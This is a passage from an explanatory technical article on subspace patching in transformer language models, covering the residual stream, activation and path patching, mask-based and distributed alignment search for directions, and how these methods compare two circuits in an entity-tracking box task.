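# Subspace patching and shared information between two circuits in transformer language models

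## Circuits, the residual stream and activation patching

Subspace patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside a trained neural network. The experimenter runs a language model on one text, replaces a small part of its internal state with the matching part from a run on another text, and observes how the output changes. Researchers use the method to find out what information that part carries. They can also use it to compare two tasks. If replacing the same part changes the model's behaviour on both, the tasks may rely on a common channel inside the model.

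Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave models short texts about objects in boxes to test whether a model uses the same internal route to retrieve an object that was in a box from the start as it does to retrieve one that arrived later. Their experiment assumes a particular account of how information moves through a transformer, the standard architecture for language models.

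### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using a lookup table (the embedding). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

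Neither the attention layer nor the MLP overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred to "embedding" because the vector often holds information about tokens other than the present one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, write the update at token position $t$ and layer $\ell$ as

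$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. A vector that layer 5 adds is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, so components can use the output of much earlier ones.

The stream is also wide, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues point out that different components can therefore write along different directions of the same vector without interfering. A direction is a weighted combination of the vector's coordinates, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. No individual coordinate is special, because the model would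 behave the same if one rotated the whole space and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way. Researchers therefore look for information in directions rather than in single coordinates.

### What an attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head reads information at some token positions and writes it at another. It does so in two steps that involve separate matrices. For the position $t$ that receives information, the head computes a query, $\mathbf{q}_t = W_Q\mathbf{r}_t$, and for each position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key, $\mathbf{k}_s = W_K\mathbf{r}_s$. The match between the two is their dot product divided by the square root of $n$, the number of entries in a key: $m_{ts} = (\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_s)/\sqrt{n}$. The softmax function turns these scores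 into weights that add up to one, so that a better match earns position $s$ a larger weight:

$$w_{ts} = \frac{e^{m_{ts}}}{\sum_{u \le t} e^{m_{tu}}}.$$

Queries and keys thus determine which positions the head attends to, and two other matrices determine what it copies from them. $W_V$ extracts a value vector from each position, and $W_O$ writes the weighted sum of these values into the stream at $t$.

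An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in more than one way. It can change what the later head copies by writing into the part of the stream from which that head computes its values. It can also change which positions the later head attends to by writing into the part used to compute its queries, in which case the later head may copy information that the earlier head never processed.

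This line of work focuses less on MLPs than on attention heads, although models need both. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the heads and left the MLPs running. They found that GPT-2 small could usually still do their task when they disabled any one MLP after the first, but failed when they disabled all of those MLPs together.

### Activation patching

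Researchers intervene on these additions to learn which ones matter for a given output. Ablation, a crude intervention, sets an activation to zero or to its average value. This disturbs everything the activation carries, which may include the text's language, grammar and topic. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one from a run on a second, deliberately chosen prompt.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". With the first as the original prompt and the second as the counterfactual, the experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output shifts from "Rome"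 towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the patch doesn't change those properties. If the counterfactual were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the two prompts would differ only in language.

The simplest patch replaces the entire residual stream vector at one token position and one layer. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the information that distinguishes the two prompts is located.

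The direction of copying affects what a patching experiment can show. Many experiments pair a prompt that the model can solve with a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information. Copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If component C needs correct input from both A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the intact run breaks the behaviour. If C needs correct input from only one of them, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone has no effect. An experimenter who only corrupted A and B one at a time in the intact run would then conclude that neither matters.

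When a model can solve both prompts, a patch can produce an answer that is correct for neither. Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two people fill containers with drinks. In one original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the people and containers and names new drinks; its correct answer is tea, which comes first. When they patched the whole final-token vector from the counterfactual run into the original run beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the vector contained the answer itself. When they patched at layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". The vector at those layers evidently carried something like "the drink mentioned first", which later layers used to retrieve the drink from the original story. Researchers call this record of an item's place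 in the context positional information, or an order ID.

### Logits and intervention accuracy

Experimenters measure the effect of a patch in two main ways. One is the change in the logits, usually in the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. The other is intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts, such as "beer" in the example above.

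How well a model appears to perform depends on the choice of readout. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences where Mary and John go somewhere, John gives something to someone, and the model must supply that person's name. The model favoured the right name over the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, since other words could also follow. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

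Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most when the measures disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are nearly a linear function of the stream, so logit differences show each contribution at roughly its true size. Probabilities distort the contributions, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy hides partial effects because it counts only whether the predicted answer ranks first, so a patch that lifts the answer from tenth place to second scores nothing, while a small improvement from second to first gets full credit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of subspace patching, also prefers logit difference to accuracy as a measure of success.

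However, logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the old answer's logit and so look like progress towards the new one. Intervention accuracy is less prone to this error when the predicted answer is as specific as "beer", since general damage is unlikely to produce that word repeatedly. Intervention accuracy is better suited to testing a definite hypothesis than to a first search for relevant components.

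### Circuits and path patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and look for the part responsible for the behaviour. The circuit they found for the task with Mary and John contains 26 attention heads.

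Ordinary patching is poorly suited to finding the edges, because a change to one head affects everything downstream. Path patching restricts the change to the direct path from a sender to a receiver. The experimenter saves the activations from both runs, then reruns the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records what the receiver would now compute. The experimenter then runs the original prompt once more, inserting only that recorded value at the receiver and letting everything after it respond. If the model now favors the right answer less, the direct path from sender to receiver mattered.

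The search begins with the heads that act directly on the logits, treats those as receivers, and looks for the heads that feed them, repeating this step back towards the input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They note that localization finds the parts that matter for a behaviour but does not consider what those parts compute. Because the search needs many runs, researchers working with large models sometimes substitute attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects in two forward passes and one backward pass (see the survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

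### Two circuits in one prompt

The box task comes from a dataset that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in 2023. In the format that Tang and colleagues use, a prompt with a single change of state looks like this:

> The lamp is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the coin is in Box 2, the drum is in Box 3, the candle is in Box 4, the ticket is in Box 5, the spoon is in Box 6. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the

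The first sentence is the DESCRIPTION, the second is a PUT operation, and the unfinished third is the query. Kim and Schuster's original descriptions had the form "Box 1 contains the peach". Tang and colleagues reversed the order of box and object so that a model could not solve the task by finding earlier text identical to the query and copying the next word.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) had already traced a circuit in Llama-7B for prompts of this kind without the PUT sentence. The study used path patching and scored each path by $(p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}})/p_{\text{orig}}$, the relative change in the probability of the correct object. It kept the paths with the most negative scores. After pruning, 72 heads remained, and the model still reached its full accuracy of 66 per cent when the output of each head outside this set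 was replaced with its average. The 72 heads fall into four groups, which the table lists in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| D | Box label in the phrase that places the object; early layers | Collects information from that phrase, including the object's position in the context |
| C | Box label in the query; middle layers | Looks back to the earlier label and fetches the positional information |
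| B | Final token, "the"; middle layers | Brings the positional information from the query's box label to the final token |
| A | Final token, "the"; later layers | Looks at the object itself and raises its logit |

Positional information passes from Group D to C to B, and so to the final token, because each group changes what the next one copies into the residual stream. Group B instead passes the information into Group A's queries, where it determines which positions Group A's heads attend to. The word "peach" reaches the end of the prompt only after this step.

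With the PUT sentence added, the prompt has two right answers. CodeLlama-13B, the model on which Tang and colleagues report most of their results, tends to list only one of them, either the object in the description or the one the PUT sentence added. Its first word was right in 91 per cent of cases, but its complete answer was correct in only about 19 per cent. Tang and colleagues therefore restricted the search to prompts on which the first word was right, and used a counterfactual prompt with all the objects exchanged for new ones. They ran path patching twice, scoring the heads by their effect on the log probability of the described object, "peach", to find the DESCRIPTION circuit, and of the added object, "watch", to find the PUT circuit. Both circuits have groups A to D, but Group D works at the "1" of the description in the first and at the "1" of the PUT sentence in the second, and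 the circuits share only some of their heads.

The degree to which the two circuits coincide does not show how far the model uses one mechanism for both objects. Group A reads the residual stream, which is a sum that does not identify the heads that contributed to it. Two entirely different sets of heads could therefore write positional information along the same directions, and the same later heads could use it in the same way. A shared head could also write different information for each object, using some of its 64 or 128 output dimensions for the peach and others for the watch. A list of shared heads cannot determine which of these is the case. Patching the whole vector at "the" cannot either, because it replaces every direction at once, whichever circuit uses it.

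## How subspace patching works and how the subspace is found

To test whether two circuits carry information along the same directions, an experimenter has to change the residual stream along only a few directions. Subspace patching does this by taking the vector from the original run and replacing the part that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from the counterfactual run. The part orthogonal to the subspace stays the same.

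### The projection formula

Let $\mathbf{h}_o$ be the residual stream vector at one token and one layer of the original run, and let $\mathbf{h}_c$ be the vector at the same token and layer of the counterfactual run. Both have $d$ entries. The subspace consists of all linear combinations of $k$ orthonormal directions, meaning unit vectors at right angles to each other. These directions are the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $V$.

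The dot product $\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$ measures how far $\mathbf{h}$ extends along direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, so $V^\top\mathbf{h}$ is a list of $k$ coordinates. Multiplying that list by $V$ turns it back into a vector with $d$ entries. The two multiplications together project $\mathbf{h}$ onto the subspace:

$$P = VV^\top, \qquad P\mathbf{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

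The remainder, $(I-P)\mathbf{h}$, has no component along any of the chosen directions. The patched state is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = P\mathbf{h}_c + (I-P)\mathbf{h}_o.$$

Prakash and colleagues describe this as removing the existing information from the subspace and inserting the counterfactual information in its place. An equivalent form, which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use, makes the size of the change visible:

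$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_o + V(V^\top\mathbf{h}_c - V^\top\mathbf{h}_o).$$

The experimenter reads the vector's coordinates in the subspace in both runs and moves the original vector by the difference. If the coordinates are the same in both runs, the patch changes nothing. If the subspace is the whole space, $P$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to an ordinary patch of the full vector.

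A case in three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Take $\mathbf{h}_o = (2,1,0)$, $\mathbf{h}_c = (5,2,4)$ and a single direction, $\mathbf{v} = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\mathbf{h}_c = (3.5,\,3.5,\,0), \qquad (I-P)\mathbf{h}_o = (2,1,0)-(1.5,\,1.5,\,0) = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0),$$

and the patched vector is $(4,3,0)$. Its first two entries add up to 7, as in the counterfactual run, where the original sum was 3. The difference between those entries is still 1 and the last entry is still 0, as in the original run. An experimenter who could only swap whole coordinates would have to exchange both of the first two and would get $(5,2,0)$, which also imports the counterfactual difference of 3.

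The result of a patch depends on the subspace, not on the directions used to describe it. Replacing $V$ with $VQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation within the subspace, leaves the patch unchanged because $(VQ)(VQ)^\top = VQQ^\top V^\top = VV^\top$. A successful patch can therefore identify a subspace, but not a preferred set of axes within it.

The formula also shows which later components a patch can directly affect. An attention head that takes the patched vector as input computes the query $W_Q\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = W_Q\mathbf{h}_o + W_Q P(\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_o)$. If $W_Q$ maps every direction in the subspace to zero, the patch cannot directly change where that head attends, apart from a small effect of the normalisation step that rescales the whole vector before each layer. In the box task, the Group A heads use positional information in their queries, so a subspace that carries this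 information to them must contain directions that their query matrices do not map to zero.

### Ablation, steering, probing and isolation

Several other techniques also work with directions in the residual stream. The table applies them to the vectors of the example.

| Operation | Resulting vector | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace patching | $P\mathbf{h}_c + (I-P)\mathbf{h}_o$ | $(4,\,3,\,0)$ |
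| Full-vector patching | $\mathbf{h}_c$ | $(5,\,2,\,4)$ |
| Zero ablation of the subspace | $(I-P)\mathbf{h}_o$ | $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$ |
| Steering with strength $\alpha=\sqrt{2}$ | $\mathbf{h}_o + \alpha\mathbf{v}$ | $(3,\,2,\,0)$ |
| Keeping only the patched subspace | $P\mathbf{h}_c$ | $(3.5,\,3.5,\,0)$ |
| Probing | $\mathbf{h}_o$, unchanged | $(2,\,1,\,0)$ |

Ablating the subspace removes the information it carried. If the model then fails, that information mattered, but the failure does not show what the information was, as a successful patch would.

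Steering adds a vector whose strength the experimenter chooses. With $\alpha = 2\sqrt{2}$, it would produce $(4,3,0)$ here, like the patch, but adding the same vector to a different original vector would overshoot or fall short of the counterfactual coordinate. The choice of strength can also be hard to justify. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they scaled the signal up tenfold, and they suspect that the directions they used could not fully override the rest of the computation. A patch needs no chosen strength because its value comes from the counterfactual run.

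In probing, the experimenter trains a small classifier to read a property from saved activations, without changing the model. Tang and colleagues trained such probes on the vector at the final "the". The probes were nearly 90 per cent accurate at predicting whether an object mentioned in the prompt was in the queried box, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The vector evidently contains this information in readable form, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

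Keeping only the selected subspace and setting everything else to zero is closer to patching, and easy to confuse with it. Tang and colleagues write that during circuit evaluation they zeroed all the subspaces their mask had not selected, so that only the desired signals passed through the model. This is a harsher test than the projection formula. A failure may come from general damage, as with any ablation, but a success would mean that the subspace is sufficient almost by itself. They do not give a formula for the patched state or say whether they also used zeroing in the runs behind their main patching results. They call those runs activation patching, so everything outside the subspace probably kept its original value. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check this in their released code.

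### Learning a mask over fixed directions

The formula requires a known $V$. To find it, Prakash et al. and Tang et al. both list candidate directions and then learn which to include.

The experimenter runs the model on about 500 prompts and saves the residual stream vector at the chosen token and layer. Prakash and colleagues extract candidate directions from these vectors with singular value decomposition (SVD), and Tang and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA). Both methods give orthonormal directions ranked by how much of the saved data lies along each. PCA subtracts the average vector first, so it ranks directions by variation alone. If SVD is run without this subtraction, the leading singular vector may point mostly towards the average. Subtracting the average affects the list of candidates but not the patch itself, because the average cancels in $\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_o$.

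Five hundred vectors span at most 500 directions, or 499 once PCA has subtracted their average. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in CodeLlama-13B and 8,192 in Llama-3-70B, so the search leaves out at least nine tenths of the space. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because the prompts follow one template and differ in few respects, so their activations probably vary along few directions that matter. Both studies print the mask as a list of $d$ entries, although it needs only one per candidate direction.

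The choice of prompts still limits what the search can find. Tang and colleagues took their 500 vectors from prompts without a PUT sentence and used them for both circuits, because this gave better patching results with fewer directions on prompts of either kind. A direction that the model uses only when a PUT sentence is present could not be among these candidates. The search seems to have missed little, since patching the selected subspace worked about as well as patching the full vector.

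The mask $\mathbf{m}$ assigns each candidate a number between 0 (left out) and 1 (included). The final values must be 0 or 1, but gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it needs the values in between. Prakash and colleagues multiply each singular vector by its mask entry before forming the projection matrix $V_{\text{masked}}V_{\text{masked}}^\top$. This squares the entry, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but means that a value of 0.5 moves the coordinate a quarter of the way to its counterfactual value.

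For each pair of prompts, the hypothesis fixes a target word. In the stories about drinks, the hypothesis that the vector holds "the drink mentioned first" makes the target "beer". If the hypothesis were that the vector holds the answer itself, the target would be "tea", and the same search would look for different directions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{m}) = -\,\mathrm{logit}_{\text{target}}(\mathbf{m}) + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

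Training adjusts the mask to minimize this loss and keeps the model's own weights fixed. Because of the minus sign, a higher logit for the target word means a lower loss. The sum adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every direction included. Suppose that including one direction would raise the logit of "beer" by 4 and including another would raise it by 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the stronger direction lowers the loss by 3, while the weaker one raises it by 0.7, so training excludes it. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subspace. Tang and colleagues chose 1.0 for CodeLlama-13B and 6.0 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

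Tang and colleagues print the loss as $\mathrm{logit} + \lambda\sum m$, without a minus sign before the logit. Minimising this loss would lower the target's logit and select directions that suppress the object the patch should produce. Their learned subspaces do the opposite, so the formula must have the minus sign that Prakash and colleagues print.

If the loss contains only the target's logit, a direction that raised the logits of all the objects in the prompt equally would lower the loss without changing the answer. Prakash and colleagues also give a cross-entropy version, which compares the patched model's whole output with the predicted one and falls only if the target becomes more likely relative to its competitors. With either loss, the experimenter can detect the problem by measuring intervention accuracy.

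Prakash and colleagues trained each mask on 80 pairs of prompts in batches of four, for a total of only 20 updates. After each update, they clipped the mask's entries to the range from 0 to 1. At the end, they rounded every entry to 0 or 1 and tested the resulting subspace on 80 other pairs. The rounding matters for the test because training used only the unrounded mask, and the held-out pairs guard against a mask that fits only the training pairs.

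### From whole components to directions

Researchers first used masks of this kind to select whole components. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-13B, which has 40 attention heads and one MLP in each of its 40 layers, or 1,640 components in total. They gave the model short arithmetic problems that assign a value to $x$ and then require the result of an expression containing $x$, and looked for the components that copy the value of $x$ to the final token before the model calculates with it.

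They described what they were looking for with desiderata, which are sets of original prompts, alternate prompts and target answers that specify what a patch should do. Their "value dependence" desideratum uses alternate prompts with a different value of $x$, and the patched model should give the alternate prompt's answer. In "operation invariance", the alternate prompt exchanges addition and subtraction, and the patched model should keep its original answer, because a component that only copies $x$ does so regardless of the operation.

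Davies and colleagues trained one mask on both desiderata and another on value dependence alone. Each kept ten components. Neither mask was trained on multiplication. The table gives the accuracy on held-out problems, counting an answer as right if its first digit is right.

| Mask | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
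| No patch | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Value dependence alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Both desiderata | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

When value dependence was the only desideratum, the mask consisted of ten MLPs, nine of them in layer 27 or later. These probably write the finished result. Replacing them changes the answer when $x$ differs, as it should, but also when the operation differs. With both desiderata, the mask kept nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP, and it also worked on multiplication. The first mask scored higher on value dependence for addition and subtraction, at 93 per cent against 84, even though it contained the wrong components.

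The later studies of directions train each mask on a single target, so the same mistake is possible in principle. Their choice of target offers some protection because the target word is not the correct answer to either prompt. A direction that carried the finished answer would transfer "tea", which the loss does not reward. But the loss does not penalise a direction that carries unrelated information along with the position. How much unrelated information is transferred depends on what else differs between the two prompts.

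The method has several names. Prakash and colleagues call it desiderata-based component masking, and Tang and colleagues call it desiderata-based counterfactual masking, both abbreviated DCM. Others shorten the name to desiderata-based masking, or DBM.

### Distributed alignment search

A mask can select only from its list of candidate directions. If the model stores information along the diagonal between two candidates, the mask can include that diagonal only by selecting both, which also includes everything else in the plane they span. For instance, if the candidates are the coordinate axes, no mask can isolate the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the worked example.

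Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) motivates it with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the hidden values sum to more than 1.8.

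For the inputs $(0,1)$ the hidden values are $(-0.34,\,0.94)$, and for $(1,1)$ they are $(0.60,\,1.28)$. Copying the first hidden unit from the second case into the first gives $(0.60,\,0.94)$, which adds up to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If that unit stored the first input, the copy would have made both inputs count as 1. The network instead stores each input along a direction that combines both units. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees makes its coordinates equal to the inputs. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the second case then gives $(1,1)$, and rotating forward again gives $(0.60,\,1.28)$, which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

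In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance. DAS starts with $k$ random orthonormal directions and patches along them for many pairs of prompts. It measures how far the outputs are from the hypothesis's predictions, then adjusts the directions by gradient descent, keeping them orthonormal. The model's weights stay fixed. The patch is the same as with a mask, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS differs from a mask only in that its search is less constrained. For eight directions in Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, DAS adjusts 32,768 numbers, while a mask over 500 candidates has 500.

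The experimenter still has to choose $k$. The simplest choice is $k = 1$, as in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which learns a single direction $\mathbf{a}$ and moves the activation along it by the difference between the two runs. Feucht and colleagues tried all sizes from 1 to 8 for questions about months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and sums. The largest size usually worked best. In one of their tests, the original prompt asks for the month two months after April, and the counterfactual asks for the month six months after October. Patching the subspace for the starting month should make the model answer "December", two months after October. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced an extension called Boundless DAS that also learns the size, by training a mask together with the rotation.

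This freedom can improve the results. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They then looked for where the network stores the two comparisons. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached an accuracy of 0.60, and the group of neurons closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73. DAS reached 1.00 in the best case, measured on the training data.

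Two further experiments in the same study show how far to trust such a score. In one, DAS found a subspace in the language model BERT that seemed to record with perfect accuracy whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace almost perfectly into a part for each word's identity, which showed that the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

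In the other, they applied DAS to networks with random weights. DAS could not control the output of small random networks, but it became increasingly able to do so once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues take this as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour. The result for larger networks also means that a search through a very large space can find directions that work by accident, which is one of several ways a successful patch can mislead.

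### Subspaces without a hypothesis

Masks and DAS both require researchers to predict the patched model's output. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole space into orthogonal subspaces without such a prediction. They observe that many properties of a text exclude each other. For example, if the previous word is "the", it cannot also be "a". They suppose that a model stores mutually exclusive values in one subspace and independent properties in separate ones.

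If so, the correct division leaves a trace in the activations. Inside a subspace that holds one property, the points gather around a few lines, one for each possible value, and each point has close neighbours. A subspace that mixes two properties contains all their combinations, so the points spread out. Huang and Hahn therefore learn a rotation $R$ that makes the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, added up over all subspaces, as small as possible:

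$$\min_R \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_n^{(s)},\,\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{n^*}^{(s)}\big), \qquad R^\top R = I.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation $R\mathbf{h}_n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbor there. Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) starts with many small subspaces of equal size. During training, it repeatedly estimates how much information each pair of subspaces shares and merges the pairs that share too much.

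Huang and Hahn tested the result by subspace patching in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had established what information certain components pass on. They changed one piece of information at a time, patched each subspace in turn, and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed across subspaces. A score of 0 means that all subspaces have the same effect, and a score near 1 means that almost the whole effect comes from one. NDM averaged 0.71 over five tests. Dividing the space by principal components gave 0.38 when the largest subspace received the components with the most variance and 0.32 when it received those with the least. A random rotation gave 0.21.

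A division of this kind would suit a comparison of two circuits because it exists before anyone chooses a task. If the effects for the peach and the watch were concentrated in the same piece, no search could have caused that. However, PCA's low score is only weak evidence against the box study, because Huang and Hahn cut the list of components into consecutive blocks, whereas a mask can pick any combination of them.

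Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, question whether one set of directions can describe the whole activation space. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, sorts activations into thousands of regions and gives each region its own centre and ten directions of variation. The candidates in the box study are local in a similar sense, since they come from a single token position in prompts of nearly identical form. They may describe that part of the space well but the rest of it poorly.

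### How the searches compare

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared DAS with several kinds of mask on the same tests. The masks selected from the standard coordinates of the activation, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few of many learned directions. The baseline was patching the full vector.

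In two of the tasks, both multiple-choice tests, the methods had to find where the model records which of the four options is correct. This variable is an order ID, like the positional information in the box task. The table shows intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | Colour questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions, Gemma-2-2B | Science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
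|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Mask, standard coordinates | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Mask, principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Mask, SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

DAS ranks first in every column, and Mueller and colleagues report that it also ranks first on most of the benchmark. This is unsurprising because, as they point out, DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the hypothesis to shape its directions. More surprisingly, masks over principal components or SAE features generally did no better than masks over the standard coordinates, which have no special status in the residual stream.

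The amount of data seems to matter for principal components. The colour questions have only about 100 training examples, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that this degraded the components. On the science questions, which have more than 2,000 examples, the mask over principal components did slightly better than the mask over standard coordinates and came within two points of DAS on Llama-3.1-8B. The box study used 500 prompts, which is between these two amounts, and its prompts are far more uniform than the science questions.

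DAS has stayed near the top in later comparisons, and newer versions have improved on the original. One team entered two extensions of DAS, which add non-linear functions during training, in a 2025 shared task that sought new methods for the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report results on a test that separates a city's country, continent and language in Llama-3.1-8B. The extensions had average accuracies of 70 to 84 per cent, against 58 to 75 for plain DAS. For the order ID in the colour questions, the gain was only three or four points. They caution that such a flexible method may be learning the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

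Shafran and colleagues found that masks over their regional directions beat ordinary masks on five of eight tasks and often came close to DAS. On the colour questions with Gemma-2-2B, *PLOT* (2026) also found full DAS the most accurate. A procedure that narrows down where to look before running DAS reached an accuracy of 0.875 in 25 minutes, about twenty times faster than full DAS. In that study, principal components did better than standard coordinates, contrary to the overall trend in the benchmark, so the ranking of fixed bases appears to depend on the method that selects from them.

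These results suggest that DAS might have found smaller or cleaner subspaces in the box study than a mask over principal components did. It could hardly have raised the intervention accuracy much, because the masks already nearly matched the accuracy of patching the full vector. Masks also make it easier to compare two circuits, because both searches choose from the same short list of components and the resulting subspaces can differ only in which components they include. However, two masks that each select a large part of that list will share directions even if the circuits are unrelated.

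## Choosing the token, the layer and the counterfactual

The projection formula combines two vectors from the same token and layer, so each subspace belongs to one site in the model. Prakash and colleagues compute the candidate directions separately for each token and layer. An experimenter therefore has to choose where to patch before searching for directions, and must also choose the second prompt that supplies the new values.

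### Between the writers and the readers

Some heads write a signal into the residual stream at a token, and later heads read it there. A patch works only after the signal has been written and before it is read. In the box task, Group B writes positional information at the final "the" and Group A reads it. Suppose the Group B heads are in layers 14 to 18 and the Group A heads are in layers 22 to 30. A patch at layer 10 does nothing, because the vector does not yet hold the position and Group B will later write the original one. A patch at layer 16 replaces what the first Group B heads wrote, but the remaining heads then add the original position, leaving a mixture. A patch at layer 20 replaces the whole signal before any Group A head reads it. A patch at layer 26 is too late for some Group A heads, which have already attended to the original object.

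The token matters as much as the layer. A patch at the query's box label would test what Group C passes to Group B, and a patch at "the" tests what Group B passes to Group A. The two circuits are easier to compare at "the", where both act on the same vector, than at the earlier box label, where Group D works at a different "1" in each.

Tang and colleagues also found that information about the contents of the queried box is combined only at the end of the prompt. Probes on "the" detected 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and 57 per cent of their detections were correct. Probes on the query's box label detected 36 per cent of the objects, and 9 per cent of their detections were correct.

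### Low-rank communication between heads

Subspace patching assumes that one head passes information to another through a low-rank signal, along only a few directions. If Group B spread the position over the whole residual stream, no small subspace could capture it. The architecture limits a head to writing along at most 64 or 128 directions, and researchers have looked in the model's weights for evidence that the true number is smaller.

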